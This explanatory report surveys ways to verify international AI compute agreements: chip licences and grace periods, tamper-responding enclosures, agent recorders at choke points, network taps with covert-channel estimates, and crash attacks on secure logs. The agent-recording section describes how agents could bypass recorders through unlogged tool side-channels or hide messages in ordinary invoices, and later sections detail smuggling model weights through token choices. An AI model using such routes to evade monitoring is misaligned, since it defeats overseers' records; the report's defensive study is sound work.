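Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing each operation would produce about 10 kilobytes of data a second per chip. If every device in a cluster of 100,000 chips kept a copy of the whole record, each copy would grow by a gigabyte a second. With a million chips, it would grow by 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. For a rule about total computing, each device could instead keep a running count of the operations that each chip had contributed to its data, which would take only about 30 megabytes for a million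 chips. But a count can't show what kind of data a model learned from, so what the device can leave out depends on the rule.

If the verifier only wants to check past work, the enclosure needs to show visible damage after tampering, but to guarantee that a chip won't break a rule next month, it has to disable the chip before an attacker can reach the guarantee processor. One method is to line the walls with a fine conducting mesh and measure its electrical properties. If someone cuts the mesh, the device could erase its keys, send a damaging voltage through the chip or blow thousands of fuses inside it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal, which would work like the heartbeats described earlier. Cooling complicates the design because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the sealed wall.

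Petrie, Aarne and colleagues argue that expiry is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, since an owner who controls the network connection can block any shutdown command. They suggest, for example, that a device should stop working unless it installs an update every three months. Alternatively, when its licence or rules expire, the device could fall back on a restrictive "baseline ruleset". This might allow any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, or specific programs the authorities had already approved.

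The baseline protects owners from an authority that refuses to renew their licences for bad reasons. It also lets an operator keep computing without submitting a log. If the baseline allows clusters of 100 chips, an operator with 10,000 expired chips could run 100 such clusters. The guarantee processors would have to limit the data passing between the clusters, and ideally keep recording. A mistake in the baseline would be hard to correct, because owners could decline to install a corrected version.

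### How much work fits into a grace period?

A chip that stopped the moment its log connection failed would be unusable, so any practical design allows some time for repairs. For 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Shavit's figure for the H100, 24 hours allows

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations and training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, took 5.8 × 10²³. One day without logging is therefore enough to train GPT-3 more than twice, or Chinchilla one and a half times. Training runs don't use a chip's full speed, but even at 40% of it, a day's computation would exceed GPT-3's total.

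| Time before the chips stop | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²² | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| 24 hours | 8.6 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips running at full speed would reach that number in eleven and a half days, and one with 100,000 chips would reach it in 28 hours. A 24-hour grace period might be acceptable for the smaller data centre but is too long for the larger one. The 90-day interval that the flexHEG reports mention for updates would be far too long a deadline for delivering logs.

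Repeated outages add up, because training can stop and later resume from saved weights. An operator with 10,000 chips and one 24-hour outage a month could do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ unlogged operations in a year, just over the EU's threshold. A verifier should therefore limit the total grace over a year as well as the length of each gap.

### Limiting time or limiting work

A licence can expire at a set time or after a set amount of work. The table compares a 24-hour licence with one that covers a normal day's work at 40% of full speed, again for 10,000 chips.

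| | Licence for 24 hours | Licence for 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Most work without a log | 8.6 × 10²³ operations | 3.5 × 10²³ operations |
| Longest wait before the chips must report | 24 hours | No limit, if they stay idle |
| What the chip has to protect | A clock that keeps time without outside power | A meter that counts all relevant work |

With a time limit, an operator who stopped reporting could run every chip at full speed until the deadline. A quantity limit prevents that, but it lets the operator save up allowance by leaving chips idle for months, then use it for a burst of unlogged work. Petrie's clock-cycle meter falls between the two, because it keeps counting down while a chip is switched on but idle.

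Combining a budget with an expiry date solves most of this problem. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a signed licence that sets both limits and that the chip can check without a network connection. The chip halts when it reaches either limit, so the budget caps the amount of unlogged work and the expiry date caps the detection delay.

### Objections and replies

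Millions of chips are already in use without these features. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware licence could be added to existing chips within a year if they had signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and secure memory. The H100 appeared to have all three, though it was unclear how much of its secure memory was free. Regulators could require the update before customers buy more chips, and manufacturers could require it for warranty coverage.

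New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would still matter for training the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Older chips would remain useful for much else after that.

An operator might also leave the licence alone and disable the throttle. Petrie's 2024 paper says only that defences against this will depend on how engineers build the throttle. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading it over the whole chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" each perform a simple but necessary task, such as directing data left or right. A block works only while it has an allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the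 blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

This would make the throttle much harder to remove, as long as no useful path through the chip bypasses the blocks. But the blocks check only for a valid licence, so the chip will stop when logging stops only if the authority refuses to issue one.

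The physical attacks described earlier are a threat here too. Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and say that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because an attacker who wanted to train a large model would need to open thousands of chips without ruining them or leaving damage that an inspector could find. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for reliable evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of a device that nobody can break. This is a reasonable aim against a company or state that wants to appear honest, but it offers little against one that is willing to break the agreement openly.

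A system that can stop chips remotely would also attract attackers. They could steal the signing keys and issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of the keys and permanently disable the chips. Petrie's off-switch paper proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. These measures reduce the risk from a single theft or fire, but each backup is another place to attack.

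Stopping everything may also be an excessive response to a logging fault. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown would disrupt unrelated work on the same system, and proposes hardware that slows AI gradually instead. If logging stopped, a chip might lose more speed as the gap grew. This would be gentler on an honest operator with a broken connection, but the reduced rate would need a time limit too, given the earlier figures for chips at 1% speed.

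Reliability conflicts with security. To keep chips working through a network failure, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. *Resourced Authority* requires that nothing a deployed model does depend on reaching the licensing authority at that moment. Both measures would prevent sudden outages but allow more unlogged work. Storing spare licences on the chip has the same effect, because five one-day licences allow five days of unlogged work. Money would be better spent on a second route for delivering logs, which would make a short deadline easier to meet.

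The hardest objection to answer with engineering is that nobody may trust whoever holds the keys. A government that could withhold licences could use the power in a trade dispute, or to favour its own companies. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest sharing the power among several states, but the number of signatures required changes who can do what. Suppose that five states hold keys:

| Signatures needed for a licence | States that could stop the chips by refusing | States that could keep them running |
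|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 5 together | Any 1 |
| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 5 | Any 1 | All 5 together |

Requiring only one signature would let a state license its own companies' chips whatever their logs show, while requiring all five would give each state a veto over everyone's computing. Three is a sensible compromise, but a state that expects to be outvoted may still refuse to join. The baseline ruleset would limit that state's losses. The flexHEG paper also suggests that owners could bind their own chips to a set of rules for a fixed time, in return for others doing the same, so that no outside authority would need to issue licences.

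### What exists now

| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Firmware that runs only if the manufacturer has signed it | On sale, including in Nvidia's H100 |
| Counters for operations, energy and data transfer | On sale, but built for debugging |
| Licences that unlock features of a processor | On sale as Intel On Demand |
| Signed reports of a chip's identity and software | On sale, with limits on large clusters |
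| Tamper-responding enclosures | On sale for small security devices, not for AI chips |
| Metering and licensing that resist the chip's owner | Designs |
| Security blocks throughout an AI chip | Design |
| Complete flexHEG device | Design, with a partial prototype that measures power use |

In a 2025 report from a workshop with hardware-security researchers, O'Gara and colleagues described research on licensing AI chips as nascent. They left basic questions open, such as what to meter and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari rated on-chip metering, embedded off-switches, flexHEG and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D". Remote disablement got the same technical rating but was rated "speculative" politically because of concerns about sovereignty. Ansari also rated control of training runs by several parties as speculative. In-person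 data centre inspection was among the few verification methods Ansari considered ready to use.

Treaty drafters have been more optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that three included firmware-based licensing and four included kill switches.

The signed reports that chips can already produce come closest to a foundation for verified logs. Nvidia's H100 can attest to its identity and firmware, using keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. In early 2025, this protection did not cover work spread over many chips, such as large training runs, but Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would extend it. Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation makes it hard to lie about which software ran, but doesn't stop an operator from running other software and producing no report. Wider coverage would not remove this limit.

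Lawmakers have concentrated on where chips are. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop advanced AI chips being smuggled to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose whether to require software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise.

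According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options for tracking chips are inspections, company statements, or signals that can be used to work out a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them.

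The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. It was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The act would help a verifier know which chips an operator has, but a company could comply without recording what those chips compute.

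## What if the work never passes through the recorder?

A recorder can protect every entry it makes and still miss any act that bypasses it. Ruling this out requires complete mediation, which means every relevant act has to pass through a point the recorder controls.

The idea comes from research on access control. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that runs a check every time a program tries to use data. The monitor had to resist tampering, run every time and be small enough to test thoroughly. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wanted systems to check every access to every object, and distrusted designs that saved time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

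If a recorder leaves one route unwatched, an event can go unlogged without leaving a gap in the log. On a single Linux machine, OmniLog comes close to complete mediation by recording every system call, whereas ordinary logging rules left many kernel attacks with no entries. A recorder has more routes to cover for an AI agent that uses several outside services, and still more for a data centre.

### Five places to record an AI agent

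HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues published in August 2026, records agents at five choke points. An agent has to use at least one of them to do anything that matters.

| Choke point | What the payment agent might do there |
|---|---|
| Model call | Ask the language model which invoices are due |
| Tool call | Instruct the bank to pay $45 |
| Message between agents | Receive an invoice from a bookkeeping agent |
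| Memory write | Save a supplier's account number for later |
| Delegation | Give another agent the job of paying |

A separate recording program runs at each point. It keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment and never follows instructions in the text it records, so an agent cannot use that text to make it skip an entry. The numbering described earlier shows when someone has removed an entry from one of these channels.

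The guarantee covers only those channels. Suppose the payment agent calls a tool to run a test script, and the script opens its own connection to the bank and pays $45. The recorder logs one call, "run the tests", and gives the next call the next number. The sequence has no gap because the payment never crossed a choke point. Agents could also hide a message in the wording of an ordinary invoice. The recorder would capture the invoice, but a reader might not notice the message.

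Sardianos and colleagues require an operator to list its unrecorded channels before making any claim of completeness. Before the system starts, the operator signs and publishes a "readiness profile" that names the channels it records and the ones it knows it does not. An investigator can later use the profile to tell whether missing evidence should have been recorded. But nothing proves that the list is complete, so an operator could leave off the channel it intends to use to bypass the recorder. Blocking all network connections except those through the choke points would be safer than trying to list every possible route.

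An operator who controls the recorders can also omit entries before numbering them. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can defeat this within one organisation. They would let an investigator name a responsible party only if recorders in separate organisations agree. This extends the method Dai and colleagues used to find SWE-agent's missing calls, which was to compare two records. HANSARD is still only a design, and its developers don't know whether a busy system could handle recording at all five points.

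### What an attested gateway proves

One way to implement a choke point is to send all of an agent's calls through a gateway, a program that logs each request before passing it on. If the gateway runs in a trusted execution environment, the processor can sign a hash of the gateway's code. The verifier compares this hash with the hash of a published version that anyone can inspect.

A valid attestation proves that a genuine processor loaded the gateway's code. If the gateway's signing key exists only inside the protected program, the verifier can also confirm that the gateway wrote the log entries, but not that the agent sent all its traffic through the gateway. An operator could send 90 calls through the gateway and 10 straight to the bank, and every attestation and log entry would still be valid.

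The bank could prevent this by accepting only payments that carry the gateway's signature, as in the earlier example of a hardware security module. This works for any service that agrees to check the signature. For other services, someone has to inspect the cables and firewalls to make sure that no connection bypasses the gateway, because the gateway's processor cannot verify this.

Attestation also describes a single moment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a chip has to run its monitoring firmware continuously, but an operator might swap the firmware out between checks. They suggest a counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip spends without approved firmware. If the count was the same at two checks, that would show the firmware had stayed in place between them. The verifier could also request attestations at random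 times and require a fast answer.

In a cluster, an operator could also mix monitored chips with unmonitored ones. The unmonitored chips could exchange data without logging it, or an unmonitored processor could send unlogged instructions to a monitored chip. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip work only with neighbours that present a certificate from the verifier.

### Undeclared work and undeclared chips

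Under an international agreement, operators would declare which AI chips they own and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of omission, undeclared work on chips the verifier knows about and the use of chips the verifier doesn't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 paper, had made much the same distinction between unauthorised training in known data centres and unauthorised data centres.

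Both checks need to be strong, because a sensible cheat will choose the less well guarded route. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of the weaker check. The cheat could also divide a violation between the two routes, keeping each part too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each check's threshold at, for example, half the overall limit.

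Two other reports address the same two problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat finding the chips and checking their use as separate policy goals. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, focus on proving which rules a computation followed, and also give ways to check a state's list of sites.

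| Report | Tools for undeclared work on declared chips | Tools for undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Activity certificates signed by the chips; network taps; power meters and other sensors | Tracking chips from factory to destruction; chips or servers that refuse unapproved work |
| Scher and Thiergart | Registers of chip use, with some jobs rerun as a check; limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Inspections and cameras; chips that attest to their location |
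| Harack and colleagues | Chips that attest to the code and data they used; network hardware that commits to all traffic | Satellite images, intelligence and data on electricity supply |

The tools in the middle column produce or check records, but those on the right mostly do not, because a hidden data centre won't have installed the verifier's recorder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that this limit applies even to chips with flexHEG devices, whose records provide no information about data centres without those devices.

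The reports differ on how to look for hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart would follow the chips rather than search for buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can start at the factories. Developers, meanwhile, can increasingly spread one training run over many small sites, which are hard to find. Baker and colleagues also put tracking first and treat satellite images as a supplement. They would check random samples of chips throughout the chips' lives, though they acknowledge that chips already sold would be a challenge.

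Searching for buildings still has some value. Harack and colleagues note that patterns of electricity use can help reveal that a data centre exists, though they reveal little about what it computes. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites as one way to avoid detection, but notes that nobody has established whether they could support training on the largest scale. Baker and colleagues add that a state would probably have to hire one of the few companies that have built such sites, whose staff might disclose the project.

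Staff could help expose both kinds of hidden work. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Baker and colleagues propose giving such people protected ways to report violations. A state could respond by using a small, closely watched team, and small teams become easier to run as AI does more of the engineering.

Scher and Thiergart's limit on data flow makes hidden work less useful instead of recording it. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow connection to everything else. That connection can carry a language model's answers to users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. An operator could still misuse each group of 128, but would struggle to combine thousands of chips in one secret training run.

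Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. They thought hardware outside the chip might take only months to design and install, whereas new features inside the chip would take years. They also described a problem shared by every tool in the middle column. An operator can open one system to inspection and keep another secret, so the operator has to show that the inspected system is the only one that matters.

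### Taps on every external link

Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, come closest to complete mediation for a whole data centre. Baker and colleagues would put taps inside the cluster, between servers or even between individual chips, where they could observe the work directly. The main obstacle is the volume of data. A server's connection can carry around 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only random samples.

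Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the taps on the links between the cluster and the outside world instead. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving a language model sends out about 40 gigabytes a second, less than one busy server might exchange with its neighbours. That volume is low enough for the verifier to have a hash of everything that enters or leaves.

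All external traffic would pass through what they call a secure gateway device. Data crosses a network in small packets, each with a header that holds its addressing details. For outgoing traffic, the process has five steps:

1. The operator and the verifier generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
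2. A component called an active warden overwrites every header field that the sender could otherwise choose freely, using these random numbers or a fixed value such as zero.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. Another processor hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate fibre.
5. The operator stores the original data, so that it can later produce whatever lies behind any hash.

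The second and third steps remove signals that hashes of the contents would miss. Whoever opens a connection picks a port number for it, and could choose 5000 to mean "no" and 5001 to mean "yes". At 1,000 connections a second, even this crude code would carry about 10 megabytes a day. Small differences in packet timing can also carry a message. The warden keeps a table of the numbers it has replaced, so replies still reach the right program.

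Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre and give each side its own copy of what passes through, so the two sides don't have to agree on a processor that both trust. Such an agreement would be difficult because nobody can fully check a modern chip for hidden functions. The operator can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the warden used the agreed random numbers. The operator also controls when the hashes are sent, to guard against the verifier's processor leaking secrets through their timing.

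If the operator decrypts incoming traffic at the edge of the data centre, the device would sit just inside that point and hash the readable data. If the traffic stays encrypted further in, the device would hash the encrypted data, and the operator would have to keep the keys.

### Challenging a hash

A verifier can't learn anything about the work from a hash alone. To check the work, the verifier picks a stored hash and challenges the operator to explain it. The operator sends the original data to a secure facility, which reruns the job and hashes the result without showing the data to the verifier.

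Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and the model sends one token (a word or part of a word) in each. Two customers' questions produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator must supply both questions and both answers, and the facility must reproduce all 150 packets exactly.

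The verifier doesn't need to challenge every hash, because the formula for test payments in the section on heartbeats applies here too. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, each random challenge picks an honest one with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent challenges find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues put the chance of detection at 96% for 3,200 challenges when 0.1% of records are false. The calculation is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.959.

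| Share of records that are false | Chance of detection with 3,200 challenges | Challenges needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95.9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 27.4% | 29,956 |

The formula does not include total traffic, so a larger data centre needs no more challenges to detect the same share of false records. But the same share of a larger total is more data. At 40 gigabytes a second, the cluster sends out about 3.5 million gigabytes a day, and 0.1% of that is 3.5 terabytes. To smuggle out a one-terabyte model, an operator would need to falsify only about 0.03% of one day's records. With 3,200 challenges for that day, the verifier would have a 60% chance of detecting this. If the verifier spread the 3,200 challenges over a year's traffic, the chance would fall to about 0.25%. The number of challenges should therefore depend on the smallest export that matters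 and how quickly the verifier needs to find it.

The formula also assumes that the operator cannot predict which hashes the verifier will choose, and that a challenge always detects a false record. Sampling the tap's hashes has a great advantage over sampling an ordinary log because the tap, not the operator, creates the list. The tap hashes every packet that crosses it, including any the operator would rather leave out.

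Storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider an extreme case in which each of the 100,000 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and sends each token in its own 200-byte packet. If the device hashed every packet separately, the verifier would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes of original data, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Using one hash for every 150 packets would cut the verifier's share to about 1.3 petabytes.

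Grouping also protects the operator's customers. A language model has perhaps 200,000 possible tokens, so a verifier who received a hash of one token in a standard format could hash every possible token and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this guessing becomes impractical with at least ten tokens behind each hash.

### What could still get out

Cankaya and colleagues expect some hidden signals to survive the warden, the largest of them in the model's answers. Language models often choose at random among several plausible next tokens, and an operator could rig those choices to spell out a secret message. Rerunning the job with the same random seed exposes most such tampering. But small rounding differences between chips can change a close choice, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches.

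The researchers estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second

At this rate, an operator could export a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, because it assumes that every chip is serving users at full speed and that the operator controls every answer, but the rate is far too high for an agreement meant to keep a model inside a building. The best remedy is to make the model's output exactly reproducible, so that the verifier has no mismatches to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that does this for a large model in commercial use, apparently with little loss of speed.

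The other channels are much smaller. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in the point where each answer breaks off. A cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day, and each faked one could carry about 13 bits, so an operator who stayed within the normal rate could send roughly 1,000 bits a day. Varying the number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond interval could carry about 19 bits per interval on a 100-gigabit link, and reordering packets from different connections could carry much more. The warden can remove most of this by fixing the number and order of packets, which leaves only the opening and closing of connections as a signal.

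Nobody has yet built the complete device. The researchers' own simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. But other groups have built hardware that cleans headers at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to require little more than a few months of engineers' time.

### Work that stays inside

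The taps only hinder the export of results, so an operator could still train a forbidden model inside the cluster, use it there, and send out only the answers. A thousand bits is enough for a sentence or two, which might be all a military planner or code-breaker needs. The design also doesn't limit hidden data coming in, so instructions for the secret work could arrive inside ordinary customer requests. Taps inside the cluster would help, but they would bring back the problem of data volume.

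The design also assumes that data can leave only through the tapped cables. Someone could carry a hard drive through the door, attach a radio transmitter or send signals along the power supply. The verifier would therefore need continuous physical surveillance of a building that the operator controls, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. They also leave aside undeclared chips elsewhere, which would have no taps.

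A verifier can limit hidden work by comparing readings from independent power or compute meters with the declared jobs, as with the meters in licensed chips. Baker and colleagues warn that estimates made from outside the chip are rough, because a chip may use anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of its capacity depending on the job. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a finer test, comparing the current drawn by one Nvidia chip with recordings of its permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, it could fail without warning if the operator had secretly run training while the verifier was making the reference recordings. Even a reliable meter can only limit the total amount of unexplained work or show when it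 happened. If a month's electricity use is 5% higher than the declared jobs account for, the meter cannot show which entries are missing, or whether the extra work was one forbidden training run or a thousand small unlogged jobs.

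## How can an innocent gap be told from a deliberate one?

Sequence numbers, counters and missed heartbeats can show that part of a record is missing, but not why. Recorders can stop because a disk fills up, a network link fails or an engineer restarts a machine, and an operator who created the gap deliberately can blame any of these.

Innocent gaps can last for months. *LoRIS* (2026) describes a network of hotel sensors in which someone unplugged a gateway by mistake, cutting off 235 sensors from 12 January to 15 March 2026. A fault can also stop only the recorder. In an example from *ARMOR* (2026), a study of faults in cloud software, a monitoring program crashes while the service it monitors keeps handling requests normally. An intruder who disabled the recorder and kept using the machine would leave the same pattern.

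### Crashing the machine as an excuse

In *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, Blass and Noubir (2017) described what they called a crash attack, in which an intruder removes the incriminating entries and then crashes the machine so that the damage looks accidental.

An intruder can disguise a deliberate gap as crash damage because a computer holds its latest changes in a cache before writing them to disk, and a crash destroys whatever is in the cache. Forward-secure loggers also replace their key after each entry, and the operating system may delete the old key before it has stored the new one, so a crash at that moment can leave no key at all. The intruder can create the same state by cutting entries from the end of the log, deleting the key and the running tag, and crashing the machine. The running tag would normally expose the truncation, but a crash could also explain why it is missing.

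A limit on how many entries a crash can destroy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cache holds at most 15,000 entries. Without a key or tag, the verifier doesn't know how long the log was before the crash, so the intruder can remove 50,000 entries and claim that the crash destroyed only the last few.

Blass and Noubir's own scheme, SLiC, makes it hard for an intruder to find the entries they want to remove. It encrypts each new entry and puts it in a random position, moving the entry that was there to the end of the file. Cutting off the end of the file would remove an unpredictable mixture of entries and probably leave the incriminating ones. The log starts with dummy entries so that the first real ones are also hard to find.

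The verifier knows the starting secrets, so it can repeat the shuffling and work out which positions the machine wrote to last. An ordinary crash can damage only those positions, so damage anywhere else indicates an attack.

SLiC's protection depends on the size of the log. Van der Veeken (2018) explains in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme* that an intruder who wants to damage one particular entry out of *n* has a 1 in *n* chance of hitting it, a much weaker guarantee than most cryptography offers. SLiC also makes the log awkward to use, because an administrator has to decrypt and reorder the whole file to search for a word.

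### An intruder who watches the log grow

SLiC assumes that the intruder sees the log only once, at the time of the attack. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) considers an insider who can read the file after every new entry. By comparing successive copies, the insider can learn where SLiC puts each new entry. They can also save a copy of the file, wait until they control the machine, restore the copy, delete the keys and cause a crash. The restored file passes verification because it is a genuine earlier state of the log, with its entries in the right shuffled order.

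Avizheh and colleagues show that a verifier that cannot trust any key information after the crash cannot distinguish this attack from an accident. The machine could store its state with an outside party, but it would have to contact that party very often. Their defence instead needs a small protected memory, such as a trusted hardware module, that hides the keys while the machine is working normally. The intruder may read and change this memory after taking over.

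The machine keeps two keys in the protected memory. One changes with every entry, and the other changes at random, on average once every *m* entries. The log doesn't show when the second key changes. An ordinary crash can destroy a key only while the machine is replacing it, so a crash will very rarely destroy the second key. If that key is missing, the verifier assumes an attack. If the intruder leaves the second key in place and restores an old copy of the log, the key will probably have changed since the copy was made, so it will be too new to match the shorter log.

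This defence works better against large deletions than small ones. Avizheh and colleagues put the intruder's chance of success at no more than

(1 − 1/*m*)^ℓ × 1/(⌊*c*/*m*⌋ + 1)

where *c* is the most entries an ordinary crash can destroy and ℓ is how many more than that the intruder removes. (The half-brackets mean rounding down.) In their test, *c* and *m* were both 16,384. An intruder who removed 16,384 entries more than a crash could explain would have up to an 18% chance of escaping detection. For 50,000 more entries, the chance would be 2.4%.

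Even these figures may be too low. The second factor in the formula depends on the assumption that the protected memory is equally likely to hold any of several possible keys. If it always holds the latest one, that factor disappears and the chances double to 37% and 4.7%. Changing the slower key more often would reduce these chances, but ordinary crashes would then destroy the key more often and cause false alarms. Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slower keys that change at different rates.

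Their scheme keeps entries readable and in order. It took about 40 seconds to log a million entries on a desktop computer, compared with 95 seconds for SLiC and 2 seconds for an unprotected log.

### Recovering the lost entries

A verifier who can recover the missing entries doesn't need to know whether an accident or an intruder removed them. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) describes a log that XORs each entry into the existing contents of several table cells. If a cell combines entries A and B, and the verifier can get B from elsewhere, XORing B with the cell gives A. Forward-secure keys determine which cells the machine uses.

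With five cells per entry, the table is only 12% larger than an ordinary log. In a log of *n* entries, the scheme can recover up to about √*n* lost ones, or 1,000 in a log of a million. A busy machine could lose far more in one crash. Avizheh and colleagues' test machine might lose 15,000 entries, and the log would need about 225 million entries for the scheme to recover them. The scheme also cannot recover an event that the machine never logged, for example because the recorder was switched off. HardLog, described earlier, avoids much of this uncertainty by sending entries to a separate device that survives the crash.

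### How often AI clusters fail

An AI data centre has so many ordinary faults that a few deliberate gaps could easily go unnoticed. Hoffman and Smith (2026) say in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 AI chips (GPUs), even a 0.01% failure rate guarantees a failure every day.

Published failure rates vary considerably. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring training job at Meta, and estimates one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster, and includes an older figure from Meta's training of Llama 3 for comparison.

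| Cluster | GPUs | Interruptions per day | Per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 training (historical) | Up to 16,384 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| Lablup | 504 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | About 32,000 | About 9 | 0.29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate | 100,000 | 80 | 0.80 |

The third row assumes eight GPUs per server. The rates in the last column differ by a factor of almost three, so a verifier can't apply one cluster's normal rate to another.

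A recorder may keep working through many of these training interruptions. For example, a faulty GPU can stop a training job without affecting the log. But of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, 185 (27%) involved maintenance, reboots, or faults in the operating system, storage drives or network equipment. Any of these could plausibly stop a recorder on the same server.

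### How long it takes to notice extra gaps

If a verifier can't explain individual gaps, it can check whether there are more of them than usual. Suppose a data centre averages 100 innocent gaps a day and the operator adds two deliberate ones each day. Over 225 days, the verifier would expect 22,500 innocent gaps. If gaps occur independently, the standard deviation of this total, a measure of its typical random variation, is the square root of 22,500, or 150. The operator's 450 added gaps therefore amount to three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

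In general, if there are *b* innocent gaps and *d* deliberate ones a day, the time needed is

days = 9*b* / *d*²

With one innocent gap a day instead of 100, the formula gives 2.25 days. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, and an exact calculation gives about four days. Random variation could make detection earlier or later in both cases.

By the 225th day, the operator would have made 450 deliberate gaps, or 75 hours of unrecorded work if each lasted ten minutes. An operator who made only one deliberate gap a day could hide more, because detection would take 900 days and the operator would have made 900 gaps by then.

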